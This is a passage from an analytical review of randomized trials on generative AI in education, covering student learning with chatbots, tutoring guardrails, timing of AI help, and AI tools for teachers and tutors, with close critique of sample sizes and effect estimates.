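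The usual criticism is that there were only about 18 people in each group. That's a serious problem for the brain measurements, because these recordings allow many comparisons, and in a small sample some will look striking by luck. It matters less for the quotation result, since a gap of roughly 15 people in 18 against 2 in 18 almost never happens by chance. But that gap is hard to interpret, because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in, and someone can fail to quote an essay while understanding its subject. Lower brain activity during a task doesn't show lasting harm either, because we'd expect it in anyone who is doing less of the task. The study is decent evidence that people pay little attention to text a chatbot writes for them, but it provides very little evidence about children's brains.

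### Producing work and supporting learning

Walker and colleagues suggest that the results vary because students use AI for different things. In "AI for producing work", the tool drafts the essay or solves the homework. In "AI for learning support", it explains material, guides practice or comments on what the student has done. They conclude that learning support appears more likely to help, though some trials of it found no benefit over ordinary materials.

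Barcaui asked 85 Brazilian business undergraduates to prepare a presentation on artificial intelligence using either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT users reported spending 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. In a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had used traditional resources showed a better understanding of the subject.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. At Middlebury College in the United States, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Those randomly assigned to have access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher than those without it on an unassisted test immediately afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher on another test a week later.

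These gains are less certain than they look. The first test had five questions and the second had ten, so both effects are a bit more than a third of a question. The later gain falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. So does a gain of 0.24 SD in the quality of an essay that students wrote without AI a week later, which may be why Walker and colleagues report no improvement in overall quality. Students in the AI group were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller, later gain is more trustworthy.

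#### Time may explain part of the difference

The Brazilian students with ChatGPT spent 45% less time on their presentation. At Middlebury, both groups spent almost the same time, about 33 minutes, because there was little else to do in the room. Contractor and Reyes therefore measured how much students learn from a given amount of study, while Barcaui measured what happens when students can also stop early. Both results can be true, because students might learn more per minute with a chatbot but still learn less overall if they study for fewer minutes.

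Other evidence also points to the importance of time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found that students using American maths software spent less time on problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot, and did worse on them when supervised. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the students who finished their homework fastest lost most from AI. AI users who took as long as their classmates scored the same as them. Homework seems much more like Barcaui's experiment than like a supervised room at Middlebury, so I expect the Middlebury gains to shrink in ordinary use. Contractor and Reyes also warn against concluding that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

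#### Why the distinction is still a hypothesis

At Middlebury, access to AI was assigned at random, and students with access chose how to use it. A research assistant read the chat logs and classified the students who used the ChatGPT account. Of these, 61% used it only to help them work, for example by explaining concepts. Another 9% only had it do the work for them, 27% did both, and the rest chatted about something else.

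The students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays, rated 1.5 SD above the control group's. A week later, writing without AI, they scored slightly below the control group. As expected from the difference between the two uses, the students who had used AI for explanations kept most of their advantage on the later test. But they made up only 9% of the AI users, about six people, and their score on that test was statistically indistinguishable from anyone else's.

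The six also chose to work that way. In Contractor and Reyes's model of this choice, a student divides effort between research and writing. Both build knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. Using AI as a tutor makes research more productive, so the student does more of it. Having AI write the essay removes one of the rewards for effort, so the student puts less into both and learns less. Students who care less about the knowledge are more likely to do this. But if that's right, they would probably have learned less without AI too, and comparing them with keener students exaggerates the harm. The same selection bias makes comparing users with non-users misleading.

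Randomizing how students use AI would solve this, and some researchers have come close. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which all learners had the same tool and researchers randomly assigned how to steer their use of it. In four of the six, steering them towards learning raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. Only two of the six, the trials in Turkey and England, are among SCALE's 52 papers, so the distinction has better support than the November update shows.

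It still isn't proof, because in Turkey the hint-giving version also had the correct solutions, and in England the steering consisted of adding notes, which help with or without a chatbot. The most awkward result is from Franco and colleagues. Their written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not change their exam scores, which should have risen if pasting were the whole problem.

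The line between the two labels is also unclear. Walker and colleagues discuss Barcaui's trial under producing work and the overall gains at Middlebury under learning support. Yet both trials gave students ordinary ChatGPT, a topic to learn and something to produce, and left the rest to them. Nothing in the two designs justifies different labels. If a trial's result influences its label, no result can count against the theory, so a fair test would assign the label before anyone knew the scores.

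### Why enjoyment and ease are poor guides

Students liked having AI in most of these studies, but that was almost no indication of whether they had learned. The pupils in England preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it more helpful, though they learned least from it. In a trial by Taneja and colleagues with 124 people who had studied biology, those who used a text-only chatbot got the lowest test scores, yet participants found it easier and more engaging than searching a textbook.

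Students can enjoy a tool and also learn more with it. At Middlebury, AI raised both enjoyment (by 11%) and test scores, and American high school students who preferred an interactive Google tool to a digital textbook also remembered more. A school that surveys students after a pilot will find out whether they'll use the product, but it has to test them to find out whether they learn anything from it.

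Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988, helps explain why better work with AI doesn't always lead to better results without it. People can hold only a little in working memory, and a task can fill it in three ways. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material. Extraneous load comes from obstacles that don't help students learn, such as a badly organised website. Germane load is the effort of making sense of the material, which is how people learn it. A chatbot that finds and organises information reduces extraneous load and leaves more room for thinking. If it also does the thinking, it reduces germane load. Students feel relief in both cases and can't easily tell which load has been reduced.

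Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for ways of practising that lower performance at the time and feel less effective, yet produce knowledge that lasts longer and carries over to new situations. One example is testing yourself instead of rereading a chapter. Students who judge a method by how well practice is going tend to give up on such methods, and a chatbot makes it easy to do so whenever the work gets hard. But a beginner who is completely lost gains nothing from struggling on, so teachers aim for what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the tasks a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. GPT Tutor's hints were meant to keep students in that zone.

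The trials suggest that students can't reliably judge how much they have learned with AI, a kind of self-monitoring that psychologists call metacognition. In Turkey, GPT Base users didn't realise that they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. Students with AI at Middlebury erred the other way, doing better on the test but rating their own knowledge no higher than the control group did. Contractor and Reyes also asked students who had worked without AI how much it would have helped them a week later. Their average guess was 25.5 percentage points, while the actual effect was 3.9. Students who had used AI guessed 3.0, so experience may correct some of the optimism.

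These theories fit the results well, but only after the fact. Whatever a trial finds, someone can say that the tool removed the right or the wrong kind of load. Few of the trials measured the kinds of load separately, so the theories are more useful for designing new experiments than for explaining these results.

### What the studies hardly measure

Barcaui's 45-day follow-up is long for this research. Most trials that retest students do so within about a week, and Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term gains. Long trials don't necessarily settle this, because many test students just as the programme ends. Google's trial in British schools lasted seven weeks and measured how students did on the next problems in the software. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) acknowledges that this gives only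 a partial view of learning, and recommends keeping each student on one kind of support for several months and then using outside exams. That is slow, and schools will be using a different model by the time the results arrive. I think it's still worth doing, because schools should help students remember a topic like gene editing for much longer than three days.

Nor do we know which students gain and which lose. The few clues conflict:

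- In Turkey, both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, and the gap was back to normal on the exam.
- Lehmann and colleagues found that ChatGPT left students with little prior knowledge further behind.
- In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained more from Google's Gemini.
- In Taiwan, adapting the order of practice problems helped beginners and students at lower-ranked schools most.

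Part of the difficulty is statistical. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves, the smallest difference they can reliably detect between the halves' effects is twice the smallest average effect they can detect in the whole sample. With 1,000 students assigned individually, the smallest detectable difference is 0.35 SD and the smallest detectable average effect is 0.18 SD. Most trials in the two reviews are far smaller, so a finding that a tool worked equally well for everyone usually means that the trial had too few students to detect a difference.

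GPT Tutor needed teachers to write out solutions and common mistakes for every problem. Fesler and colleagues worry that poorer districts will instead fall back on free general-purpose chatbots. If those are the tools that hurt unassisted scores, AI could widen the gap between schools even if every student had access to it, though no trial in either review tests this.

Fesler and colleagues found no research on how AI affects students with disabilities who have an Individualized Education Program, the legal plan for special education in American schools, or a 504 plan, which sets out accommodations such as extra time. These students might gain a lot from a tool that reads aloud or rephrases a question as often as they like, but they might also be the most tempted to let it do their work. Many tools also work best in English, which is a problem for students who are still learning it.

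The November update added two short trials on social and emotional development, both with college students. Cachia and colleagues gave 486 undergraduates at three American institutions either their usual support or six weeks with Flourish, an AI app that combines coaching conversations with mood check-ins and exercises. Flourish users reported more resilience and belonging and less loneliness. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't improve significantly. Since the comparison group got nothing new, some of the benefit could come from the attention and expecting the app to help.

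Chan and colleagues dealt with that problem better by giving their control group something to do. For 14 days, 134 university students wrote about a social dilemma, either in a private journal or in a chat with one of three AI companions. All three companions raised students' confidence in handling social situations. The one that affirmed whatever students said increased good moods the most, while the one that asked empathetic questions reduced bad moods the most and improved the widest range of social and emotional skills. The differences between companions could easily be due to chance, because each group had only about 33 people.

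Both tools were designed to make people feel better, and adults used them for a few weeks. Neither trial shows what happens to a 13-year-old who asks a chatbot for homework help every evening instead of phoning a friend, or who starts to treat the chatbot as a friend.

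## Which features of an AI tutor matter

In March, Fesler and colleagues concluded that AI tools with teaching guardrails, such as hints in place of answers, look more promising than general-purpose chatbots. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) similarly warns about using ChatGPT without guardrails. But of the 20 papers accepted in March, only the one on the Turkish trial compared the two kinds of chatbot on an unassisted test, and students who used the tutor with guardrails did no better than those who used a textbook. Hamsa Bastani, who co-wrote that paper, told Fesler and colleagues that students keep getting round the guardrails, and asked whether researchers could build a "science of guardrails". Later trials have tested several of the obvious guardrails, and some didn't help.

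### Withholding the answer

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, found that students can learn less when AI feedback starts with a hint than when it gives the answer immediately. They recruited 199 American college students online, with an average age of about 32. The students worked through 13 tasks on the multimedia principle (people learn better from words with pictures than from words alone), and GPT-5 gave feedback on each attempt. One group first got encouragement and a hint, and saw the correct answer with an explanation only if they kept struggling. The other group got the answer and explanation after their first attempt. On a test straight afterwards, the group with immediate answers averaged 11.24 out of 20 and the group with hints averaged 10.40, a gap of about 0.27 SD.

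The hints group felt more encouraged and more independent, and reported more mental effort. Students who needed three or more attempts on many tasks scored lower on the test, so Cao and colleagues suspect that many in the hints group rushed past the hint to reach the answer. That may be right, but students who find the material hard also need more attempts, and would probably score lower with any kind of feedback.

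A simpler explanation is that the hints group got fewer explanations. When students in that group answered correctly on the first attempt, the system praised them and gave some advice for further study, while the other group still got an explanation of why the answer was right. Eight of the 13 tasks were multiple choice, so some of those correct answers must have been guesses.

This result probably doesn't contradict the Turkish one, even though Walker and colleagues liken the immediate answers to those of a general-purpose chatbot. Cao's students had to attempt each task before they saw the answer, whereas the Turkish students could ask for the answer first and copy it. A full explanation after a real attempt may well help learning even if answers on demand harm it.

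One of the March papers fits this reading. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi gave 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain a physics question and a chatbot to help with it. Students did better when the chatbot explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave only the solution. Fesler and colleagues cite step-by-step reasoning as an example of a guardrail, but a chatbot can explain every step without withholding anything. The result therefore supports good explanations more than it supports hints. The students also had the chatbot's help while they worked, so the result doesn't show what they could do alone.

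Other designers leave the tutor's answers unchanged and add advice on how to study. *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support* (Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, who used a GPT-4o chatbot to study physics or English. One group's chatbot added prompts about why the material was useful, another's added prompts about learning strategies, and a third group used the standard version. Neither addition improved students' knowledge, effort, interest or use of strategies, and the strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant to them. With about 80 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 SD or more, so a modest benefit is still possible.

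Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the guidance may matter more than the type of tool. The school's teachers supplied the Turkish tutor with solutions and common mistakes, whereas a language model wrote Cao's hints, and Fütterer's prompts added nothing about physics or English. This reading is sensible, and it gives schools a reason to ask vendors what information the product has about their curriculum and their pupils' usual errors.

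This explanation doesn't fit every detail. Cao's system drew on teachers' slides for both groups, so a lack of teaching material can't explain why the hints did worse. In Turkey, the teachers' solutions compensated for a model that got only half the problems right. A current model would gain less from them, though it might still benefit from the list of common mistakes. None of the 52 papers ran a direct test, which would give two groups the same answer-withholding tutor and add the teachers' notes for only one of them.

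The right amount of help may also depend on the student. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), which neither SCALE review includes, reports a five-week trial with 121 high school physics students. Low achievers improved by 0.67 SD with AI-written hints, and middle achievers declined by 0.54 SD with the ordinary answers in their workbook. High achievers made no significant gains and got worse at regulating their own learning. The low achievers' gain with hints differs from what the "expertise reversal effect" would predict. In that effect, methods that help beginners, such as worked examples, stop helping or even get in the way as learners advance, which suggests that weak students need full solutions most. But dividing 121 students by both achievement and type of help leaves only about 20 in each group, so the trial's numbers are very rough.

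### Socratic questioning

A Socratic chatbot withholds answers and asks questions that lead the student towards them. By October 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had Socratic or dialogue-based products for students, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Dialogue at Scale* (2025). There is much less evidence on whether these products improve learning than on whether students like them.

The results seem to conflict even on whether learners like Socratic chatbots. Blasco and Charisi also compared a Socratic chatbot with a direct one, and students engaged more with the Socratic version but rated it less helpful. In Degen and Asanov's *Beyond Automation* (2025), 65 trainee teachers in Germany spent five minutes refining a research question with a chatbot. Those given a Socratic chatbot felt more supported in thinking critically and independently than those given one with no special instructions.

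Fesler and colleagues suggest that students may like direct chatbots best, Socratic ones next and general-purpose ones least, or that their preferences depend on the context. A simpler explanation is that the students in Belgium and Spain rated how helpful the chatbot was, while the trainee teachers rated how well it supported their thinking. Someone trying to finish a problem could easily find constant questions less helpful, even if the questions make them think more. Neither rating measures learning, and Cao's students learned less from the feedback they found more encouraging.

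Kao and colleagues did measure students' skills. In their trial, 90 tenth-graders at a Taiwanese high school did science inquiry activities with the Socratic prompts of ChatGPT's Study Mode, with feedback from classmates, or with neither. The Study Mode group scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking, and reported more confidence and engagement. These results are encouraging for Study Mode as a whole, but no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain could have come from the Socratic questions, the chatbot's feedback, or simply access to a capable chatbot.

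Newer experiments, too recent for the November update, could separate the effects of these features. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a classroom trial in which students revise an essay with one of two chatbots, both instructed not to supply answers or text. One diagnoses the student's argument and chooses critical questions to match, while the other works from a single tutoring prompt. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compares a Socratic programming tutor with one that teaches students to write better prompts, and also looks at how students use a chatbot afterwards. In both experiments every student has AI, so a difference in results would come from the kind of tutoring.

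### When the help arrives

Many teachers would let students struggle with a problem before helping them. Research on "productive failure" supports this, because people often learn more from an explanation after they have tried and failed. Software can enforce the wait by locking the chatbot at first, but the results of trials appear to conflict.

Fischer and colleagues gave 334 German university students 25 minutes to study economics. Some had only a textbook, some also had a GPT-4 chatbot that looked up passages in the course material, and some got the chatbot after a ten-minute delay. Students with the chatbot outperformed those without it, and those who had it from the start did best. But the delay cut students' time with the chatbot by 40%, so we can't tell whether the delayed group did worse because help came too late or because they had less of it. Fesler and colleagues list this result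 among the gains students made while they had access to AI, so it is little evidence of how students do without it.

In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) let software decide when to unlock the chatbot for some students. Others could use it throughout, and others not at all. The 105 participants, all university students in Spain, read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on them. The software tracked how long each student had spent on a task, how many attempts had failed and whether the student had used AI on earlier tasks. The researchers had trained it on simulated students, rewarding it for unlocking the chatbot after a struggle and penalising it for doing so too early. After the tasks, everyone played a drawing game to clear their short-term memory, then took a test without AI.

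In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), graduate students in an American data science course wrote hints for someone else's faulty code. One group worked alone, one could look at a hint from GPT-4 at any time, and one had to write a hint before seeing GPT-4's and then revise it. The group that wrote first produced better hints than the group that worked alone. About 45% of the hints written without AI identified none of the mistakes in the code, compared with 12.5% of the revised hints.

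Walker and colleagues contrast these two trials, because Rotter and colleagues found a significant benefit over unrestricted access and Singh and colleagues found no significant difference in learning. The average test scores are strikingly similar in pattern:

| | No AI | Delayed AI | Unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in Spain (out of 8) | 5.25 | 5.11 | 4.03 |
| Data science in the US (out of 10) | 5.70 | 5.67 | 4.75 |

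In both trials, students with delayed access scored about the same as those without AI, and students with unrestricted access scored lowest. The gap between delayed and unrestricted access was 0.59 SD in Spain and about 0.53 SD in the American course. The American result wasn't statistically significant because only 15 students with delayed access and 20 with unrestricted access remained in the analysis, after a misprint in the syllabus led some students to think the final test was optional. With groups that small, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.96 SD or more.

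The Spanish result is also less solid than it looks. Rotter and colleagues assigned only nine whole sessions to conditions, but analyzed the data as if they had assigned each student separately. Differences between sessions, such as how tired or talkative the students were, could therefore explain more of the gap than the analysis allows for. Of the students with timed access, 43% never used the chatbot, either because the software never unlocked it or because they chose not to. Students with timed access sent an average of 2.5 requests, compared with 11.3 for those with unrestricted access. The benefit may have come from using less AI, regardless of timing, in which case a school could get the same result by switching the chatbot off.

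Other trials in the update varied timing in a different sense. Rai and colleagues gave 90 American programming students the same Socratic tutor and varied only whether the tutor or the student started the conversation. The tutor offered some students help when they seemed to be struggling and waited for others to ask, so both groups could get help early. Their computational thinking improved about equally, though the trial could have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

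Meyer and colleagues gave 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 feedback on a finished draft of an English essay, either from a teacher, from GPT-4 immediately, or from GPT-4 after the same wait as for a teacher. The students' revisions and later writing were about equally good in all three groups. Students found immediate AI feedback more useful and motivating but spent no longer revising. Everyone had already written a draft, so delaying the feedback could not help by making students do that work themselves first.

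Morris and Maes got a different result with 148 adults recruited online who had just done a coding tutorial. Walker and colleagues write that delayed feedback improved "code quality", but in their summary table they report only that the code was more complex. More complex code can be worse, so this is weak evidence for delaying feedback.

These results can't be added up into a general rule about timing, because requiring students to try first, limiting their minutes with a chatbot, making them ask for help and making them wait for comments on a draft are different interventions. The results also depend on the comparison group. A delay can look helpful compared with unlimited access but show no benefit compared with no AI, as it did in Spain.

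### Choosing the next problem

Software can also adapt the practice itself, and the evidence on this comes from a better trial. Chung and colleagues ran it in the Taiwanese programming course, where all 770 students had the same GPT-4o tutor and only the order of the practice problems differed. One group got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other group, a language model turned records of each student's learning behaviour into signals, which an algorithm based on reinforcement learning used to choose the next problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different choices, gets a score for the outcome and gradually favours choices that score well.

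After five months, the students with adaptive practice scored 0.15 SD higher on a certification exam taken without AI. Chung and colleagues think the gain came from greater engagement, not from the number or difficulty of the problems.

An effect of 0.15 SD is small, and by the simple formula for chance error, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.3 SD. The design is still unusually informative because the course lasted months, students took the exam without help, and both groups had the same chatbot. Choosing the order of problems may also be harder for students to get around than a guardrail inside the chat, because pestering the tutor for answers won't change which problem comes next. Two of the researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, had seen in Turkey how readily students ask for answers.

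Other trials of structured practice give only modest support:

- Anand and Idan had 179 American undergraduates study machine learning for three days and gave some of the novices using ChatGPT a conceptual roadmap with a recommended order of study. Walker and colleagues call the improvement "significant" in their text and the benefits "marginal" in their table.
- In American middle schools, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that an AI tutor helped with practised material only when pupils had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.
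- Jain and colleagues had 20 programming students plan their code with AI feedback. Some also traced how the plan would run, step by step, but this didn't significantly improve the code they then wrote without AI.

### Adding a tutor or a lesson

In most of these trials, students worked alone with the software. Google's LearnLM team and outside partners involved other people in two trials of the company's own tools.

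The British trial, run with the maths platform Eedi, involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. For seven weeks they got maths help by text chat. Some chatted with human tutors, and others got messages from LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, after an expert tutor had checked each one. Students with the supervised AI did 5.5 percentage points better on later topics than those with human tutors alone.

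A human tutor is a much tougher comparison than a textbook or no help, so even matching human tutors would have been a good result for LearnLM. Tutors particularly liked its Socratic questions. But students never used the model without supervision, so the trial can't separate the quality of its drafts from the judgement of the tutors who checked them. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the trial had only 165 students. The result is most relevant to a school that already pays for online tutors and wants them to work with AI. The trial didn't test what would happen if a school with no tutors bought the chatbot alone.

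In the Sierra Leone trial, some of the 1,423 pupils used Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini, in half their maths lessons. They worked in pairs towards objectives set by their teacher, with prepared prompts, and discussed the work as a class. The comparison group had ordinary lessons. The gain of 0.258 SD is therefore the combined effect of Gemini and the other changes to the lessons. Pair work, clearer objectives and class discussion might have raised scores without Gemini. To test this, researchers would need a group that had the same lessons with a worksheet instead of the chatbot.

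Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, perhaps because they knew better what to ask. Anand and Idan similarly found that American students learned more from ChatGPT if they were good at writing prompts and checking the replies, although grades and prior knowledge made no difference. In Taiwan, where software chose the problems, beginners gained most. Weaker students may plausibly do better when the tool or a teacher makes more of the decisions for them, but the two trials differ in too many ways to prove it. The teachers in Sierra Leone made many of those decisions, so a school that simply gave pupils Gemini for homework shouldn't expect the same gain.

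## What AI does for teachers and tutors

Researchers have tested AI tools for educators much less often than tools for students. The number of papers on educator tools rose from eight in March to 12 by November. Two of the 12, the Brazilian trial of essay feedback and Google's British trial with human tutors, also count as student-facing, which leaves ten about educators alone.

In March, Fesler and colleagues wrote that they had found very few strong studies of teachers in US K-12 settings. They found four, and only two of those studied classroom teachers.

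| Who used the tool | What the tool did | Educators studied |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom teachers | Gave feedback on the questions they asked in class | 369 |
| Classroom teachers | Showed them through smart glasses which pupils were stuck | 8 |
| Tutors | Suggested replies during online maths sessions | 783 |
| Instructors on an online platform | Gave feedback on how they responded to students' ideas | 414 |

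The March evidence on American classroom teachers came from 377 people, eight of whom took part for about an hour of class time. None of the four studies tested AI for lesson planning, although that may be what teachers use it for most. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* cites a survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, Australia, three-quarters of whom used AI to develop curriculum resources. The November update added only one study of an educator-facing tool in US K-12 schools, which had 874 teachers and was about progress reports. The evidence on lesson planning comes from England and Turkey.

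### Lesson preparation

The evidence that AI saves teachers preparation time comes from a single trial, by Roy and colleagues (2024), of 259 teachers in 68 English schools who taught science to Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13). For ten weeks, one group could prepare lessons with ChatGPT and had a guide to using it, while the other prepared without AI. The teachers with ChatGPT spent about 25 minutes (31%) less on preparation each week, which implies about 55 minutes rather than 80.

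The time savings are self-reported, and the teachers knew which group they were in, so those given ChatGPT may have been inclined to report that it saved them time. The reported savings also seem somewhat high given how often teachers used the tool. According to Fesler and colleagues, teachers saved 27% of their preparation time in the first five weeks and 31% in the last five, while the share of lessons for which they used ChatGPT fell from 39% to 29%. Fesler and colleagues suggest that teachers had learned where the tool helped most. But if all lessons took equally long to prepare, even cutting the preparation time for 29% of them to zero would save only 29% of the total. Perhaps teachers kept ChatGPT for the lessons that needed the most work, or reused what it had written earlier, but they may also have overestimated the savings.

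Experts rated the lessons without knowing whether the teacher had used ChatGPT, and found no detectable difference in quality. Blind rating is a good safeguard because many people have strong feelings about AI-written material. But a lesson can look fine on paper and go badly in class, and the trial did not measure what pupils learned. Walker and colleagues also note that teachers used ChatGPT mainly to write questions and quizzes, which is a narrower task than planning a whole lesson.

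Helen Poet of England's National Foundation for Educational Research told Fesler and colleagues that she wanted to know how less experienced teachers could benefit without spending extra time checking the content for mistakes. An average saving of 25 minutes doesn't show this, because a new teacher may have to look up an error that an expert would spot in seconds.

Saving time on one task doesn't necessarily shorten the working week. In Brazil, automated essay feedback did not change the total hours teachers worked at home.

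### Advice during a tutoring session

The best-known trial of AI for educators tested a tool that advises tutors while they teach. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, built it for FEV Tutor, an American company whose tutors teach maths by text chat. Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The tutor can get help as follows:

1. The tutor clicks a button in the tutoring platform.
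2. The software collects the lesson topic and the ten most recent chat messages, and replaces the names of the tutor and pupil with placeholders.
3. It sends these to GPT-4, along with instructions to follow a particular teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.
4. The tutor sees three suggested replies, each based on a different strategy.
5. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for a new one or choose another strategy from a menu, and then decides what to send.

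The instructions in the third step come from an earlier project called Bridge. Its researchers asked experienced educators to think aloud about how they would respond to pupils' mistakes, then turned that reasoning into instructions for a language model. FEV's tutors often sent scripted replies such as "Please try again." The tool was meant to suggest better replies when tutors needed them, which an occasional training day can't do.

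In the first pilot, suggestions took more than 30 seconds to arrive, which frustrated tutors, so Wang and colleagues made the software faster before the trial. Tutors also preferred the suggestions when the model could see more of the conversation, but sharing more messages meant sending more of a child's words to an outside company. The team limited the model to ten messages as a compromise between tutors' preferences and children's privacy.

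#### What the trial found

The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 in nine schools in a southern US district. The pupils were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level on the state test. SCALE's tables list 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. In the current version of the paper, FEV randomly assigned 900 tutors, but only 783 of them taught the district's pupils during the trial, and the analysis covers 1,013 pupils.

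The main outcome was whether pupils passed the "exit ticket", a short quiz at the end of a session that they take without the tutor's help and must pass to move on to the next lesson. Pupils passed it in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access to Tutor CoPilot and 62% when the tutor didn't. The true gain could plausibly be between 1 and 7 percentage points.

Tutors used the tool in 29% of the sessions where they had it. If the whole benefit came from those sessions, the gain in them was about 14 points (4 divided by 0.29), which is why SCALE's tables give a range of "4–14". That calculation assumes that having the tool made no difference in the other 71% of sessions, but it may have, because these tutors also got extra training and could have remembered earlier suggestions.

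Wang and colleagues originally planned to use end-of-year maths scores as the main outcome. But the platform matched each pupil with whichever tutor was free, so most pupils alternated between tutors with and without the tool, and few had much exposure to it. The researchers therefore used results from single sessions as the main outcome instead. They found no effect on the end-of-year test, which is unsurprising because pupils had similar exposure to the tool.

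They also roughly estimated the effect of a full programme. If each of 30 sessions raised a pupil's chance of passing the exit ticket by 4 percentage points, the pupil would pass 1.2 more on average. In the previous year's data, each extra pass was associated with an end-of-year score 0.02 SD higher, so the expected gain is 0.024 SD. Even this may be optimistic, because pupils who pass more quizzes probably differ in other ways that raise their scores. Detecting an effect that small would take about 16,000 pupils. But Wang and colleagues put the cost at about $20 per tutor per year, so a small benefit could still be worth the money.

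#### Did weaker tutors gain more?

The gains looked largest among tutors who had been performing worse. With Tutor CoPilot, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65% for pupils of lower-rated tutors and from 61% to 68% for pupils of less experienced tutors. Fesler and colleagues list this among their main findings about educators and suggest it could help reduce inequality, because poorer schools employ more novice teachers.

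The evidence that lower-rated tutors benefited more than higher-rated ones is weaker than these numbers suggest. The numbers show that lower-rated tutors benefited, but testing whether they benefited more requires a direct comparison of the two groups' gains, which Wang and colleagues report in an appendix. After allowing for experience, the gain was 5.9 points larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors than for the highest-rated third, with a plausible range from about −1 to 13. The difference by experience was about the same size and just as uncertain. The trial therefore can't rule out that all tutors gained equally, though it makes sense that struggling tutors would have more to gain from good advice.

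In the chat logs, tutors with the tool had about 10% higher odds of asking a pupil to explain something and about 10% lower odds of giving generic praise. These shifts are small, since only about 3% of tutors' messages asked for an explanation in the first place. The tool didn't significantly reduce how often tutors gave away the answer. In interviews, tutors said the tool was helpful but complained that some suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's grade.

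Loeb is an author of both the trial and the reviews, and Rose Wang, the trial's first author, worked part-time for FEV to build the tool into its platform. These ties are less likely to have distorted the results because the researchers registered their plan before they saw the data and reported the outcomes that didn't improve, including pupils' ratings of their tutors.

### Reports on teaching and progress

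Other tools give teachers a report after the lesson. The report describes what happened, but teachers have to work out what to do about it, whereas *Tutor CoPilot* gives tutors a sentence to send.

Demszky and colleagues tested two tools that analyse how teachers talk. In their 2023 trial, 414 instructors on an American online platform for high school students could get automated feedback on "uptake", which means building on what a student has just said. Uptake rose by 10%, the instructors talked 5% less, and students had a better experience of the programme. In the 2025 trial, 369 maths and science teachers got weekly emails and feedback in the TeachFX app over five months of ordinary classroom teaching. The feedback covered "focusing questions", which probe how a student is thinking. Teachers asked 20% more of these questions, but the feedback had no discernible effect on how much students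 talked or reasoned.

The contrast between the two trials suggests that better teaching technique does not necessarily mean more learning. Focusing questions are useful because students have to explain something to answer them. If teachers ask more of these questions and students don't reason more, the extra questions may have been poor, or there may have been too few to matter, since a 20% increase could mean going from five questions to six.

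Reports on students' progress have a slightly better record. In South Korea, Kim and colleagues (2021) followed 234 home tutors and 2,220 students for 12 weeks. Some tutors got weekly AI-generated reports on each student's performance, use of time and areas of difficulty, and their students did significantly better on assessments. Some of these tutors benefited less because of what the researchers call "technology overload". A home tutor with about ten students can read each student's report and act on it at the next visit, which would be much harder for a teacher with 150.

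Holstein and colleagues (2018) tested smart glasses that showed teachers immediately which pupils were struggling. Eight American middle school teachers and 286 pupils took part, and only some of the glasses showed this information while the pupils practised with tutoring software. Teachers moved their attention to the struggling pupils, and the gap in learning between stronger and weaker pupils narrowed. The idea is appealing because teachers can easily miss a quiet pupil who is stuck. But each pupil used the software for only 60 minutes, and with eight teachers, one or two who were unusually good at helping struggling pupils could have affected the result.

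Lim and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest trial with classroom teachers, involving 874 American teachers who used ASSISTments, a platform for setting and marking assignments. For eight weeks, some teachers got the usual reports, while others could also request an AI summary that listed common gaps in understanding, named students who might need support and suggested what to review. Students whose teachers could request summaries started and completed more assignments, but their scores didn't significantly improve.

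It isn't clear how the summaries had this effect, because teachers' recorded behaviour on the platform didn't significantly change. Teachers may have done something the software couldn't record, such as reminding a student in the corridor. The unchanged scores are also hard to interpret, because if the extra assignments came mostly from students who usually skip them, those students could have lowered the class average even while others improved. Still, a school that buys such summaries can expect more finished homework at best, and there is no evidence yet that its students will learn more.

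### Drafting feedback

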